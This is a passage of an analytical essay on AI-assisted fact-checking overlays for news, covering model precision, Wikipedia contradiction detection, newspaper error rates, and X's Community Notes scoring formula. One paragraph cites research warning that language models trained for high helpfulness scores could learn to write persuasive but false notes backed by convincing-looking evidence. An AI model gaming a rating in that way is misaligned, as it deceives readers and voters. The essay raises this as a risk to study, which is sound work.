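Of the 51 findings that Bayer could settle, 13 were wrong, or about a quarter. Nine of the 13 were second or third findings, which ChatGPT often added without being asked. The first finding in each answer was right in 24 of the 28 cases that Bayer could settle (86%), compared with 14 of 23 (61%) for later findings. The sample is small, but showing readers only the model's first finding on each article may be an easy way to raise precision.

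At least four of the 13 mistakes apparently came from a garbled copy of the page. For example, ChatGPT reported that an inflation-adjusted price was missing, although the price displayed normally in Bayer's browser. An extension can read the page as the reader sees it, which should prevent some of these mistakes, but OpenErrata's trouble with dates suggests it won't prevent them all.

Mistakes that come from not being able to read a source will be harder to avoid. The article on the siege of Tunis dated some surrenders to March 237 BC. ChatGPT rejected the date because the ancient historian Polybius gives no month, but the article had taken it from a modern book that ChatGPT probably couldn't open. Hog Farm, an editor who writes about military history, concluded that the tool has strong potential for checking an article against itself but is useless for anything that requires a book. The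 same problem arises when a news article relies on interviews, court files or leaked documents that the reporter had access to and the model did not.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes a test without this built-in demand for errors. The team built a system, CLAIRE, that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. In one case, an article said that a French nobleman became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table on another page dated the title 23 years earlier.

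CLAIRE works on short statements that make sense on their own. For each one, it searches Wikipedia and uses the results to choose its next search. It can also distinguish between people or places with similar names, or explain a technical term. It then scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1, and a person makes the final decision.

The researchers drew 700 facts at random. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as contradictions, and people confirmed 23, a precision of 52%. From this they estimate that at least 3.3% (±1.7 points) of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The true figure could be higher, since CLAIRE may have missed some. Over half of the contradictions in a larger collection concerned numbers, and many of those numbers differed by only one, often in a date.

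CLAIRE's precision of 52% is much lower than ChatGPT's, but its task was harder because it had to check whatever fact came up, and nearly all of the facts were sound. It also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it would probably do better with a current one. On a separate set of facts, about four in ten of which had contradictions, CLAIRE's scores ranked a contradicted fact above a sound one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

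CLAIRE's typical false alarms had causes that are also common in news. It confused people who share a name and mistook rounded figures for errors. It compared statements about different times, which in news would mean treating a morning death toll of 12 and an evening toll of 19 as a contradiction. It also had trouble distinguishing what somebody believes from what is true, and newspapers often quote people who are wrong.

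Semnani and colleagues also built CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights doubtful claims, and tested it with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the extension than without it, even though they could use search engines and chatbots in both cases. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the editors spent no time on clean pages. The editors also knew how to dismiss a bad flag, whereas an overlay shows its notes to ordinary readers, most of whom won't check them.

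### Why an accurate checker can still write mostly wrong notes

CLAIRE's precision is low because nearly all claims are true, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose that each news article contains 40 checkable claims, that 2% of these claims are false, and that a model catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. In 100 articles, 80 claims are false and 3,920 are true. The model catches 64 of the false claims and wrongly flags about 78 of the true ones, so only 45% of its 142 notes are right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true claims, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and 77% of its notes would be right.

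CLAIRE wrongly flagged about 3% of the facts that had no confirmed contradiction (21 of roughly 677). At that rate, only about a third of the notes from the model in the example would be correct.

It is therefore better to make the model cautious, even if it then misses more errors. Suppose a stricter standard of evidence cuts the false alarm rate to 0.5% but also cuts the share of errors caught from 80% to 50%. The overlay would then show 40 correct notes and about 20 wrong ones per 100 articles, a precision of 67%. Readers would see 24 fewer correct notes and 58 fewer wrong ones, which looks like a good trade for a tool that criticises other people's journalism.

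### How many errors newspapers make

The 2% in the example is an assumption, but researchers have measured something close to it. Since 1936 they have sent newspaper stories to the people quoted or described in them and asked those people to mark any errors. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest US study of this kind in 2005.

The online magazine Slate reports that about 69% of 3,600 such sources answered one of Maier's surveys and found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. That is about 1.05 errors each time a source reviewed a story. If each story contained 40 checkable claims, 2.6% of them were wrong. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table from Maier's paper in which eight American studies found between 0.77 and 1.52 errors per story, or 1.9% to 3.8% of 40 claims. Some of these counts are probably high for this purpose. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that nearly half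 of the stories in Maier's study had a factual error, and that the share reached 61% only when subjective complaints, such as a story being sensationalised, were included.

So 2% is a reasonable guess for local newspapers, and perhaps a little low. Short local stories may well contain fewer than 40 claims, which would raise the rate further. A more rigorously edited newspaper might have far fewer errors. The table shows how much the error rate affects precision when the model catches 80% of false claims.

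| Share of claims that are false | Precision if the model flags 2% of true claims | Precision if it flags 0.5% of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 45% |
| 2% | 45% | 77% |
| 2.6% | 52% | 81% |

The same model would be much less reliable on a carefully edited newspaper than on a sloppy one. An operator who measured its precision on error-prone websites would therefore overestimate its precision on the best newspapers.

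Models would probably catch fewer than 80% of newspaper errors, though. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares the American results with those from the two European countries. In American stories, the most common factual errors that sources reported were misquotations (21.0% of stories), wrong headlines (14.7%) and wrong numbers (12.9%). A model can look up a number, but it usually can't check what somebody told a reporter on the telephone. The errors were also mostly minor. American sources rated factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

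Newspapers correct few of their errors. In Maier's own account, in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories led to a published correction. Most sources never complained, but even the 130 stories whose sources said they had told the newspaper led to only four corrections. An overlay would therefore have plenty to add. Published corrections are also a poor answer key for testing a model, because the model could correctly flag many errors that newspapers never admitted.

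Corrections are useful for learning what kinds of mistakes journalists make. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted real corrections at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper company, into types. They then wrote test cases with realistic errors of those types and asked language models to mark the wrong words. The errors included wrong units of measurement and kanji misconversions, in which a writer types a word by its sound and the software inserts the wrong characters.

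GPT-5.4 scored only 52% on this test. The score, called F1, combines precision with the share of wrong words that the model found, so a model that found half of the wrong words and was right about half of the words it marked would score 50%. Much of this may not carry over to English, which has no kanji, and marking the exact wrong words is stricter than noticing that a sentence contains an error. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about ChatGPT's 28 out of 31, because ChatGPT could pick any error in a long Wikipedia article, whereas the Nikkei test scored the models on particular errors chosen in advance.

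### Finding what an article leaves out

The American sources in Maier's study complained more often about missing information than about any factual error. They said 27.9% of stories lacked something essential, compared with 34.5% in Switzerland. Checking an article sentence by sentence does not find these omissions.

*GitSearch* presents a system that looks for missing information before it searches the web. It writes notes for posts on X in three steps:

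1. A language model reads the post, along with any notes that volunteers have proposed, and lists the gaps. For each gap it gives a type, a short description, a search query and a severity score from 1 to 5.
2. A model with web search tries to fill the most serious gaps and writes up what it finds as a short article with links.
3. A model without web search condenses the article into a note. It may use only what is in the article, and must copy the links exactly.

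There are six types of gap. An unsubstantiated claim has no evidence behind it. A contradiction is a conflict within the post or between proposed notes. A vague reference mentions something like "recent reports" without saying which. Missing context means, for example, a percentage without a time period or starting figure. Source verification applies when somebody still has to look up a named source. Missing coverage means the existing notes ignore part of the post.

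In one of the paper's examples, a post accused Democrats of voting to make the government publish sexual images of children. The post didn't name the law, and five proposed notes contradicted each other about what the law allowed. The system treated the missing name as a gap and identified the law as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

The same steps can be applied to news. Here is an invented item:

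> Burglaries in Eastbrook rose by 50% last year, police figures show. The town closed both its youth clubs the year before, and a recent study has linked such closures to crime. Opposition leader Anna Hill said the council had ignored repeated warnings.

Assume that every sentence is true. The first step might produce this list:

| Gap | Type | Severity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the previous year normal, and how many burglaries were there? | Missing context | 5 | Eastbrook burglary figures, last ten years |
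| Which study, and where did it take place? | Vague reference | 4 | Research on youth club closures and crime |
| Who warned the council? | Unsubstantiated claim | 3 | Eastbrook council minutes on youth clubs |

Suppose that the search turns up the police figures and the study, which covered a large city, but no council minutes. The model then has to leave the warnings out, because it has no evidence about them either way. Since the number of burglaries is the most serious gap, the note might read:

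> Police recorded 60 burglaries in Eastbrook last year, up from 40 the year before. The 40 was the lowest figure in ten years, and the average over those years was 75. Source: police figures.

This note is useful because readers who thought Eastbrook was in the middle of a crime wave learn from it that burglary is still below its usual level.

### How well the notes did

The dataset behind *GitSearch* contains 78,698 posts about American politics. The researchers tested the system on 488 of the most recent, from May to September 2025, all of which already had at least one note with helpful status. The system wrote a note for 99% of them. A rival method, which summarises notes that volunteers have already proposed, could handle only 54%, because the other posts had no suitable notes to summarise.

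Two people who knew American politics then compared notes on 100 of the posts, 50 each, and scored how helpful each note was from 1 to 5:

| Who or what wrote the note | Average helpfulness | Share of notes with all the necessary context |
|---|---|---|
| *GitSearch* | 3.87 | 87% |
| The same model with ordinary web search | 3.44 | 65% |
| Volunteers (notes with helpful status) | 3.36 | 69% |
| A summary of the volunteers' proposed notes | 3.14 | 53% |

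The judges preferred the system's note to the volunteers' in 69% of comparisons and to the note from the ordinary web search in 59%. The second comparison is more informative for anyone building an overlay, because both methods used the same model and a single call with web search. The system did better because it worked out what was missing before it searched. Its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the notes. All the methods were about equally accurate, so their notes differed mainly in the context they gave.

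There are two reasons for caution. Volunteers wrote their notes soon after the posts went up, while the system searched the web later, when more evidence was available. Every test post also already had a helpful note, so the system never had to decide whether a post needed one. On a newspaper's site, where many articles need no note, a tool that writes one 99% of the time would add more unnecessary notes than readers would tolerate.

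The system was also weaker on missing context than on plain contradictions. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the system's notes against the volunteers' on a scale from 1 to 5. For missing context or missing coverage, the notes scored only about 2.2 to 2.3 for completeness and for agreement with the facts in the volunteers' notes. Scores were lowest for vague references, partly because posts can be as cryptic as the single word "FIRED." News articles usually name the people and laws they are about, so an overlay should have less trouble with vague references.

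The low scores for missing context are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 scored each note by comparing it with one a volunteer had written, so a note that supplied a different but equally useful fact would lose points. Its scores also agreed only moderately with those of the human judges. The notes may have scored low partly because sensible people often give different answers when asked what a post leaves out.

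### Deciding which missing fact matters

A checker looking for omissions has no sentence to test, as it would with a false statement, and every article leaves out almost everything about its subject. The checker has to decide which missing facts would change a reader's mind and whether the reader's view needs correcting.

If burglaries had fallen by 10% in the towns around Eastbrook in the same year, a note could give that figure instead of the ten-year average. It would be just as accurate and well sourced, but it would make Eastbrook look worse rather than better. Which note is right depends on what readers took from the article. The average corrects readers who concluded that Eastbrook is dangerous, while the figure for nearby towns corrects those who concluded that burglary is rising everywhere. Someone could find out which conclusion readers drew by asking a sample of them, but not by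 searching police records.

Including both facts helps in this case, but a note that kept adding facts would soon become an article of its own. Somebody also has to decide which omissions are serious enough to deserve a note. A model asked what context is missing will always find something, as it will when asked for at least one error. The severity score in *GitSearch* could serve as a cut-off, so that only gaps scored 5 lead to a note. The system currently uses the score only to decide what to search for, and an operator would have to check whether readers agree that the gaps a model scores 5 are serious.

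Porlezza and colleagues cite earlier research in which sources claimed that nearly half of all articles contained errors, while reporters often insisted that their work was accurate. Sources have a stake in the coverage, and a politician may consider any story that omits their party's main argument incomplete. Precision is therefore hard to calculate for notes about missing context, because two honest graders could reach very different figures for the same 100 notes. The Tribune's vaccine headline was an unusually clear case because the article itself stated the uncertainty that the headline left out.

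### New and exclusive stories

People who work with newer tools can be very enthusiastic about them. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026) describes an AI agent that nearly finished checking 82 photos from X overnight. He has worked on automated fact-checkers for eight years and had tuned this agent on a couple of hundred examples. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent found an interview that placed their first meeting around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, although the Xbox edition didn't reach shops until June 2005.

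Caulfield calls the checks brilliant and predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. The examples are impressive and suggest that tests on models from 2024 and 2025 understate what is now possible. But Caulfield was the only judge and picked which examples to show. Some of the 82 photos were authentic, and Caulfield doesn't report how many of those the agent wrongly called fake, so readers can't calculate its precision. Caulfield also doesn't say how many fakes it missed. Checking a photo with a caption is a different task from choosing among 40 claims in an article. Caulfield says the results still need human validation, which an overlay that publishes notes automatically would skip.

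Many of the 82 checks drew on older fact-checks, because the photo was a variation on something people had already debunked. Caulfield points out that this is normal in fact-checking, but it gave the agent a lot of material, which it is much less likely to have when the news is an hour old.

*GitSearch* reports that GPT-5.2 rated the system's notes on posts from May 2025 at 3.51 for helpfulness, and its notes on posts from June to August between 2.98 and 3.16. The scores didn't fall steadily, and the subjects of the posts may have differed from month to month. Still, the researchers think that evidence on the web builds up over time, and they warn that the system may be less reliable on breaking claims than it is on average. Even the newest of these posts were no longer breaking news when the system searched for evidence.

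Exclusive reporting is even harder to check, because at first there is no other coverage to compare it with. Suppose a story quotes two unnamed officials as saying that the finance minister is about to resign. A model can't check whether they said it. If it searches for news of a resignation on the first morning, it will find either nothing or a denial from the ministry. Finding nothing isn't evidence against the story, since other outlets wouldn't have reported it yet. A denial is weak evidence, because governments also deny stories that turn out to be true.

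A language model could treat a story as unsupported even when a second newspaper has confirmed it, because the model may not see the second report. *GitSearch* notes that its method favours sites that allow automated programs to read them, and many news publishers don't.

Developers could measure how bad this problem is by testing the model on a few hundred past exclusives, including some that proved false. They would give it only the pages that were online within an hour of each story's publication, then grade its notes against what came out later. The stories would have to come from after the model's training data ends, since that data might otherwise include how they turned out.

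Until an overlay has passed a test like this, it should flag a claim in an exclusive only if it has concrete evidence against the claim. OpenErrata tries to follow this rule for all claims. Notes on missing context need a separate rule, because a model can always add that no other outlet has confirmed a story, which is true of every scoop on its first day, including accurate and important ones.

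## The Community Notes voting rule and what it would do on a news article

On X, a formula turns volunteers' votes on a note into a score, which largely decides whether the note appears. X publishes the formula and the votes, so anyone can work out how the same rule would work for notes on newspaper articles. Notes on most articles would not get enough votes to pass.

### The formula

The formula comes from Twitter's own team. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced it during the pilot, and it is still the core of X's scoring. A "helpful" vote counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software tries to predict every vote as a sum of four parts:

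> predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- **μ** is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's generosity. It is positive for someone who likes most notes and negative for someone who is hard to please.
- **iₙ** is the note's helpfulness, and this number decides whether X shows the note.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.

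The software starts with guesses for these numbers, compares its predictions with the actual votes, and keeps adjusting the numbers to reduce the errors. People who tend to vote alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers. Which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*), so a positive viewpoint doesn't mean left or right. X repeats the whole calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to Laprevotte.

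Suppose six people with long voting records rate three proposed notes on the Chicago Tribune's vaccine headline. The overall mean is 0.5 and all six are averagely generous. Earlier votes have given Ann, Bob and Cat a viewpoint of +1, and Dan, Eve and Fay a viewpoint of −1. Leaving out some penalties that come later, the formula gives these results:

| Proposed note | Ann, Bob, Cat | Dan, Eve, Fay | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
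|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The vaccine is safe and this headline is scaremongering." | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "There is no evidence so far that the vaccine caused this death." | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| "Investigators have not established whether the vaccine contributed." | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the "scaremongering" note, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for Ann and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for Dan. Both predictions match the votes exactly, so the viewpoint term accounts for the difference between them with helpfulness at 0. On the "investigators" note, Ann and Dan both voted 1. Any viewpoint that raised the prediction for Ann would lower it for Dan, so only a higher helpfulness fits both votes.

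A large majority doesn't help a one-sided note much. If 90 people like Ann rate the "scaremongering" note helpful and 10 people like Dan rate it unhelpful, it has 90% support. That is enough to pass the pilot's old 84% rule, but the bridging formula still puts its helpfulness at about zero.

If only Ann's side votes, either the note's helpfulness or its viewpoint could explain the votes. The software penalises all large values, but it penalises a large helpfulness five times as heavily as a large viewpoint. With raters at +1, it therefore attributes five-sixths of the support to the note's viewpoint and one-sixth to its helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they considered showing a poor note worse than missing a good one.

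In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users outside the programme, Democrats found the notes chosen by the formula about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points more helpful.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still gives each person a single viewpoint number to avoid fitting noise. During the pilot, a second number per person barely improved the predictions. This approach may suit American politics unusually well, since Goyal and colleagues cite research finding that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in Congress. An overlay on newspapers would also cover stories about a new bypass or a school closure, which may not divide readers by left and right. If drivers on the left and right all like an unfair note about cyclists, the formula could mistake the drivers' support for agreement between opponents.

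### What else a note has to pass

To be shown, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between -0.5 and 0.5. The "scaremongering" note meets neither condition, and the "no evidence" note fails on helpfulness.

A note also needs at least five ratings, and its helpful votes must exceed its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. Raters can tick reasons for their vote, such as "incorrect information", and X also uses these reasons to filter notes. X then holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes to collect more votes. The wait can last up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status.

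Some votes don't count. In the original version, the software ran the formula once to give each note a provisional label, then dropped raters whose early votes matched those labels less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings before the second and final run.

A note is labelled "not helpful" if its score is low enough (−0.08 or less in the original version). X has since added a more direct test, which requires that at least three raters from each side have voted and that both sides mostly reject the note.

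Since November 2025, X has also had a second scorer, called the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core formula has evaluated them. The calculations below cover only the core formula.

### The penalty on notes with few votes

The "investigators" note has a helpfulness of 0.5 in the table, but X would not show it. The penalty on helpfulness also pulls down any note with few votes. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine (8.97) imaginary votes of "not helpful at all", which real votes have to outweigh.

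The calculation uses residuals. To get a vote's residual, take the vote and subtract what the formula would have predicted without the note's helpfulness, which is the overall mean plus the rater's generosity plus the match of viewpoints. If the prediction was 0.5 and the person voted 1, the residual is 0.5. A note with *k* votes and an average residual of *r* gets this score:

> helpfulness = r × k / (k + 8.97)

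A note's helpfulness therefore reaches 0.40 if *r* is at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*). For the "investigators" note, *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 6, so its helpfulness drops to 0.20 even though everybody liked it. It would need another 30 votes of the same kind to reach 0.40.

| Average residual | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 9 |

An average residual of 0.8 is hard to reach. It means, for example, that people whose predicted rating was only 0.2 all voted "helpful".

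Because of the penalty, an extra "helpful" vote can make a note fail. With 36 votes and an average residual of 0.5, a note scores just over 0.400 and passes. If a generous rater with a predicted rating of 0.8 then votes "helpful", that vote adds a residual of only 0.2, and the note's score falls to 0.396, so it fails.

The penalty is useful because a handful of votes can easily be luck or the work of a few friends. But it holds back a lot of notes that people seem to like. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that passed all the main tests except the one for helpfulness. About a third of them (178,783) would pass that test too if they received more votes like the ones they already had, but most never will. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more votes that counted after their first day, and 69% got none after their third.

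### How many votes a news article would get

Suppose that 100,000 people read an article, 0.5% of them have the extension, and 2% of those vote on a note. The note would get 10 votes from 500 users. If only 10,000 people read the article, it would get one vote.

| Readers | Votes | Average residual needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.99 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 360,000 | 36 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.44 |

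A note can't pass with one vote, because even a residual of 1 would be unusual. With ten votes, it passes only if nearly everyone who was expected to dislike it votes "helpful". The notes X publishes have a median of 57 ratings, and at these rates an article would need 570,000 readers to get that many.

Both percentages are guesses, and 0.5% is high for a new extension. The share of users who vote is probably easier to raise. If the extension asked users directly to vote and 10% did, the article with 100,000 readers would collect 50 votes, and the note would need an average residual of only 0.47. But some of those users would presumably vote without reading the sources.

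Each note needs its own votes, so an article with several notes needs more votes in total. If ten voters each rate one of five notes, the average note gets two votes.

The rule would work much better on the few stories that reach very large audiences. The Tribune's headline had 54.9 million views on Facebook. At the same rates, it would get about 5,500 votes if the extension showed notes in the feed and every view came from a different person. An overlay that covered only such stories could still be useful.

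### A lower bar for a small overlay

The figure of 8.97 applies only to X. It is 0.15, the size of the penalty, multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. A small overlay that ran X's code on its own votes would get a different figure. In the early Birdwatch pilot, notes had only about 10 ratings on average. At that level the figure is 1.5, and the bar is far lower:

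| Average residual | Votes needed on X | Votes needed with 10 ratings per note |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2 |

The separate minimum of five ratings would still apply, but the "investigators" note would now pass with its six votes, and a note on an article with 100,000 readers would have a real chance of passing.

The lower bar would also give bad notes a better chance of appearing. Suppose a note is so unclear that each rater is equally likely to vote "helpful" or not, and the predicted rating is 0.5 for everyone. With the lower bar, the note needs six "helpful" votes in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 64. If an overlay had 1,000 such notes with six votes each, about 16 would appear by luck. At X's figure, the note would need 36 "helpful" votes in a row, which practically never happens. A group trying to get a bad note shown would also find it much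 easier to organise six votes than 36.

An operator who copied the code might not notice any of this. The bar would also rise as the overlay grew and notes collected more ratings, without anyone deciding to raise it. It would be better to set the figure deliberately, after checking which notes pass at different settings.

### New voters all look neutral

The formula also depends on an estimate of each rater's viewpoint, and a few votes give little evidence of it. If a newcomer rates one note "helpful", they may be generous, the note may be good, or they may share its politics. The penalties resolve this ambiguity by keeping the newcomer's estimated viewpoint close to zero. Goyal and colleagues explain that the formula therefore treats new raters as neutral until they have voted enough. They consider this both a strength and a weakness, because votes from apparently neutral people have the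 most influence on a note's helpfulness score.

The "scaremongering" note shows how the formula can go wrong when a reader is new. Ann's viewpoint is +1 and the note's is 0.5, so the formula predicts a vote of 1 from her, and her "helpful" vote adds nothing. A new reader with exactly Ann's opinions starts with a viewpoint of zero, so the formula predicts a vote of 0.5. A "helpful" vote from this reader therefore has a residual of 0.5 and counts as impartial support.

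In a new overlay, no rater has a voting history, so the viewpoint term would do almost nothing at first. The bridging rule would be little more than an average of the votes with a penalty for low turnout. An overlay could advertise the same rule as X and still let the side with more users choose the notes for its first few months.

X's original formula included only raters with at least 10 ratings, and Meta also requires 10 before a person's votes count. Someone who votes on 2% of the notes they see would have to see 500 notes to cast 10 votes, which takes 100 days at five notes a day. Enthusiasts will reach 10 much faster, but they may not be typical of readers.

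The raters also need to have voted on some of the same notes. On X, a post can reach people of all opinions. If the readers of a left-wing paper and a right-wing paper vote only on notes on their own paper's articles, the two groups have no notes in common. Since the plus and minus signs are arbitrary, the software can't tell whether a +1 at one paper corresponds to a +1 or a −1 at the other.

One solution is to have each volunteer, on signing up, rate the same 20 old notes on subjects where people are known to disagree. That would take a few minutes and give everybody a rough position on a shared scale. People could lie about their opinions, but the operator would at least have a starting estimate.

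Better formulas can reduce the number of votes needed. Goyal and colleagues propose one that gives more influence to people whose votes, after allowing for viewpoint, have tended to match a note's final assessment. They tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On notes with many votes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as X's formula. If that carried over, a note that needs 36 votes would need 22 to 27. "Accurate" here means close to the score a note gets once all its votes are in, because there is no independent measure of helpfulness. The formula also relies on people's earlier votes to decide how much influence to give them, so it would be of little use to an overlay in its first weeks.

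### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different way to deal with the penalty. A new note would appear if its votes were at least as good as those of several notes that X has already published. The earlier notes could be about any subject, because the rule compares only votes.

The software sorts the raters into two sides by the sign of their viewpoint. For each side, it records four things: the strength of the support, the strength of the opposition, the number of votes, and the number of votes from people far from the centre. It measures support and opposition relative to how generous each rater usually is, and limits how much any one person can add. Here is an invented comparison:

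| | Earlier published note (side A / side B) | New note (side A / side B) |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 2.4 / 1.8 | 2.9 / 2.0 |
| Opposition | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Votes | 8 / 6 | 9 / 6 |
| Votes from far from the centre | 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 |

The new note is at least as good on all eight numbers, so the earlier note counts as a precedent. If side B's opposition had been 0.6, it wouldn't count, however much side A liked the new note. The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

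1. It has at least five precedents.
2. No note that X rejected did at least as well on all eight numbers.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, or about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the other conditions after one more strongly negative vote from either side.

Under this rule, a vote that is more favourable than the rater's usual one can never hurt a note.

Laprevotte tested the new rule by replaying the votes on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using older notes as precedents. The new rule would have published 105,019 notes, compared with the 91,670 that X published. These included 75.4% of the notes X published and 35,945 that it did not. When both published the same note, the new rule would have done so a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

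Laprevotte judged the additional notes by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, who are less likely to have come to a note because they cared about its subject. These raters found the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about as often as the notes that only X had published (86.5%) but less often than X's published notes as a whole (90.8%). X later labelled only 31 of the additional notes "not helpful".

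A replay can't show what would happen if X adopted the rule. Once a note appears, more people see it and vote on it, and their votes may differ from the earlier ones. Of the additions, 34.1% no longer met the rule's conditions by the time X locked their status, so the system would have to keep rechecking them. The rule also makes it easier for a small organised group to push a note through. The random raters rated whether the notes were helpful, which doesn't establish that the notes were true.

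The method would also help newspapers less than its purpose suggests. The additional notes had a median of 50 ratings, so most had far more votes than a note with 10. In the replay, votes from people with no record before the test period did not count, and on a new overlay nobody would have a record. An overlay could perhaps use X's published notes as precedents, since the subject doesn't matter, but it would first need to find out how generous its own raters are and which side they are on. The method looks more useful for an overlay in its second or third year.

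Meta started with X's formula but now combines separate scores for helpfulness and consensus, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). The helpfulness score is based on the number of "helpful" ratings from people with enough voting history. This change hasn't produced many more notes, as Meta has reported publishing only 6% of those proposed.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

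The formula measures whether people with different voting records agree that a note helps, not whether it is true. If Ann, Dan and everyone else were fooled by a false note, it would get the same score as a correct one.

The designers argue that opponents rarely agree on a wrong note. In the interview with Baxter and colleagues, Coleman also defends leaving some correct notes hidden. If half the audience will think a correct note is biased, it won't inform them, and showing it may reduce trust in the whole system. Protecting that trust is a reasonable aim for a tool that depends on goodwill, but it means a hidden note may well be true.

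The argument is weakest when a note is wrong in a way that neither side notices. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom are members of X's team, warn that language models trained to get high helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive but false notes. The models could also assemble convincing-looking evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for voters to spot.

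Agreement is also less informative if people vote for whatever they expect to win. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost the right to write notes partly based on how well their ratings match the final result. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared votes from before and after that change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who voted in both periods, the correlation between their votes and whether a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

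The researchers suspect that minority raters were adapting to the majority. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same autumn and the programme was expanding quickly, so the new policy may not be the only cause. Still, an overlay could avoid the problem by not rewarding people for voting with the majority. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose votes are consistent, even if they often disagree with the result.

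Some evidence comes from posts that X users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts with the notes that appeared on them. Posts that Grok judged false had a published note 7.0% of the time, and posts it judged true 1.6% of the time. The figures make it possible to separate the work of the writers from that of the voters:

| | Judged false by Grok | Judged true by Grok |
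|---|---|---|
| Posts on which someone proposed a critical note | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| Of those posts, share with a published critical note | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Posts with a published critical note | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Writers were 2.5 times as likely to propose a note on a false post as on a true one. Voting then improved the ratio by a factor of 1.8. So the voters seem to favour notes on false posts, but the writers' choice of posts has a larger effect. An overlay whose AI writer proposes notes on everything would lose that initial selection and depend more on the voters to reject notes on true claims.

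Grok makes mistakes, so these rates of truth and falsehood are not exact. A published note on a true post isn't necessarily an error. Of these notes, 37.4% addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details rather than the main claim. A note on the Tribune's headline would belong in this group, so such notes can at least pass the voting rule.

CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports on a study of 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after the worldwide launch. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited poor ones such as blogs or tabloids.

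This is a very good result, but vaccines are a favourable subject because researchers had studied them intensively and many of the false claims were familiar. Notes on a local corruption story would have much less evidence to draw on.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less encouraging results for health notes that voters had rated helpful. A language model judged about 11.7% of the notes irrelevant and about 14.0% incorrect. Two human experts then examined 89 notes that were relevant but, according to the model, incorrect. They traced the problems to three main causes: the cited source didn't support the note, the note misread or distorted the source, or the note drew too broad a conclusion.

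The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the vaccine reviewers recorded accuracy and source quality separately, while the language model could count a true note as incorrect if its sources didn't support it. Some of the model's objections may also have been wrong. Together, the results suggest that voters rarely approve a plainly false health note but often don't check the links.

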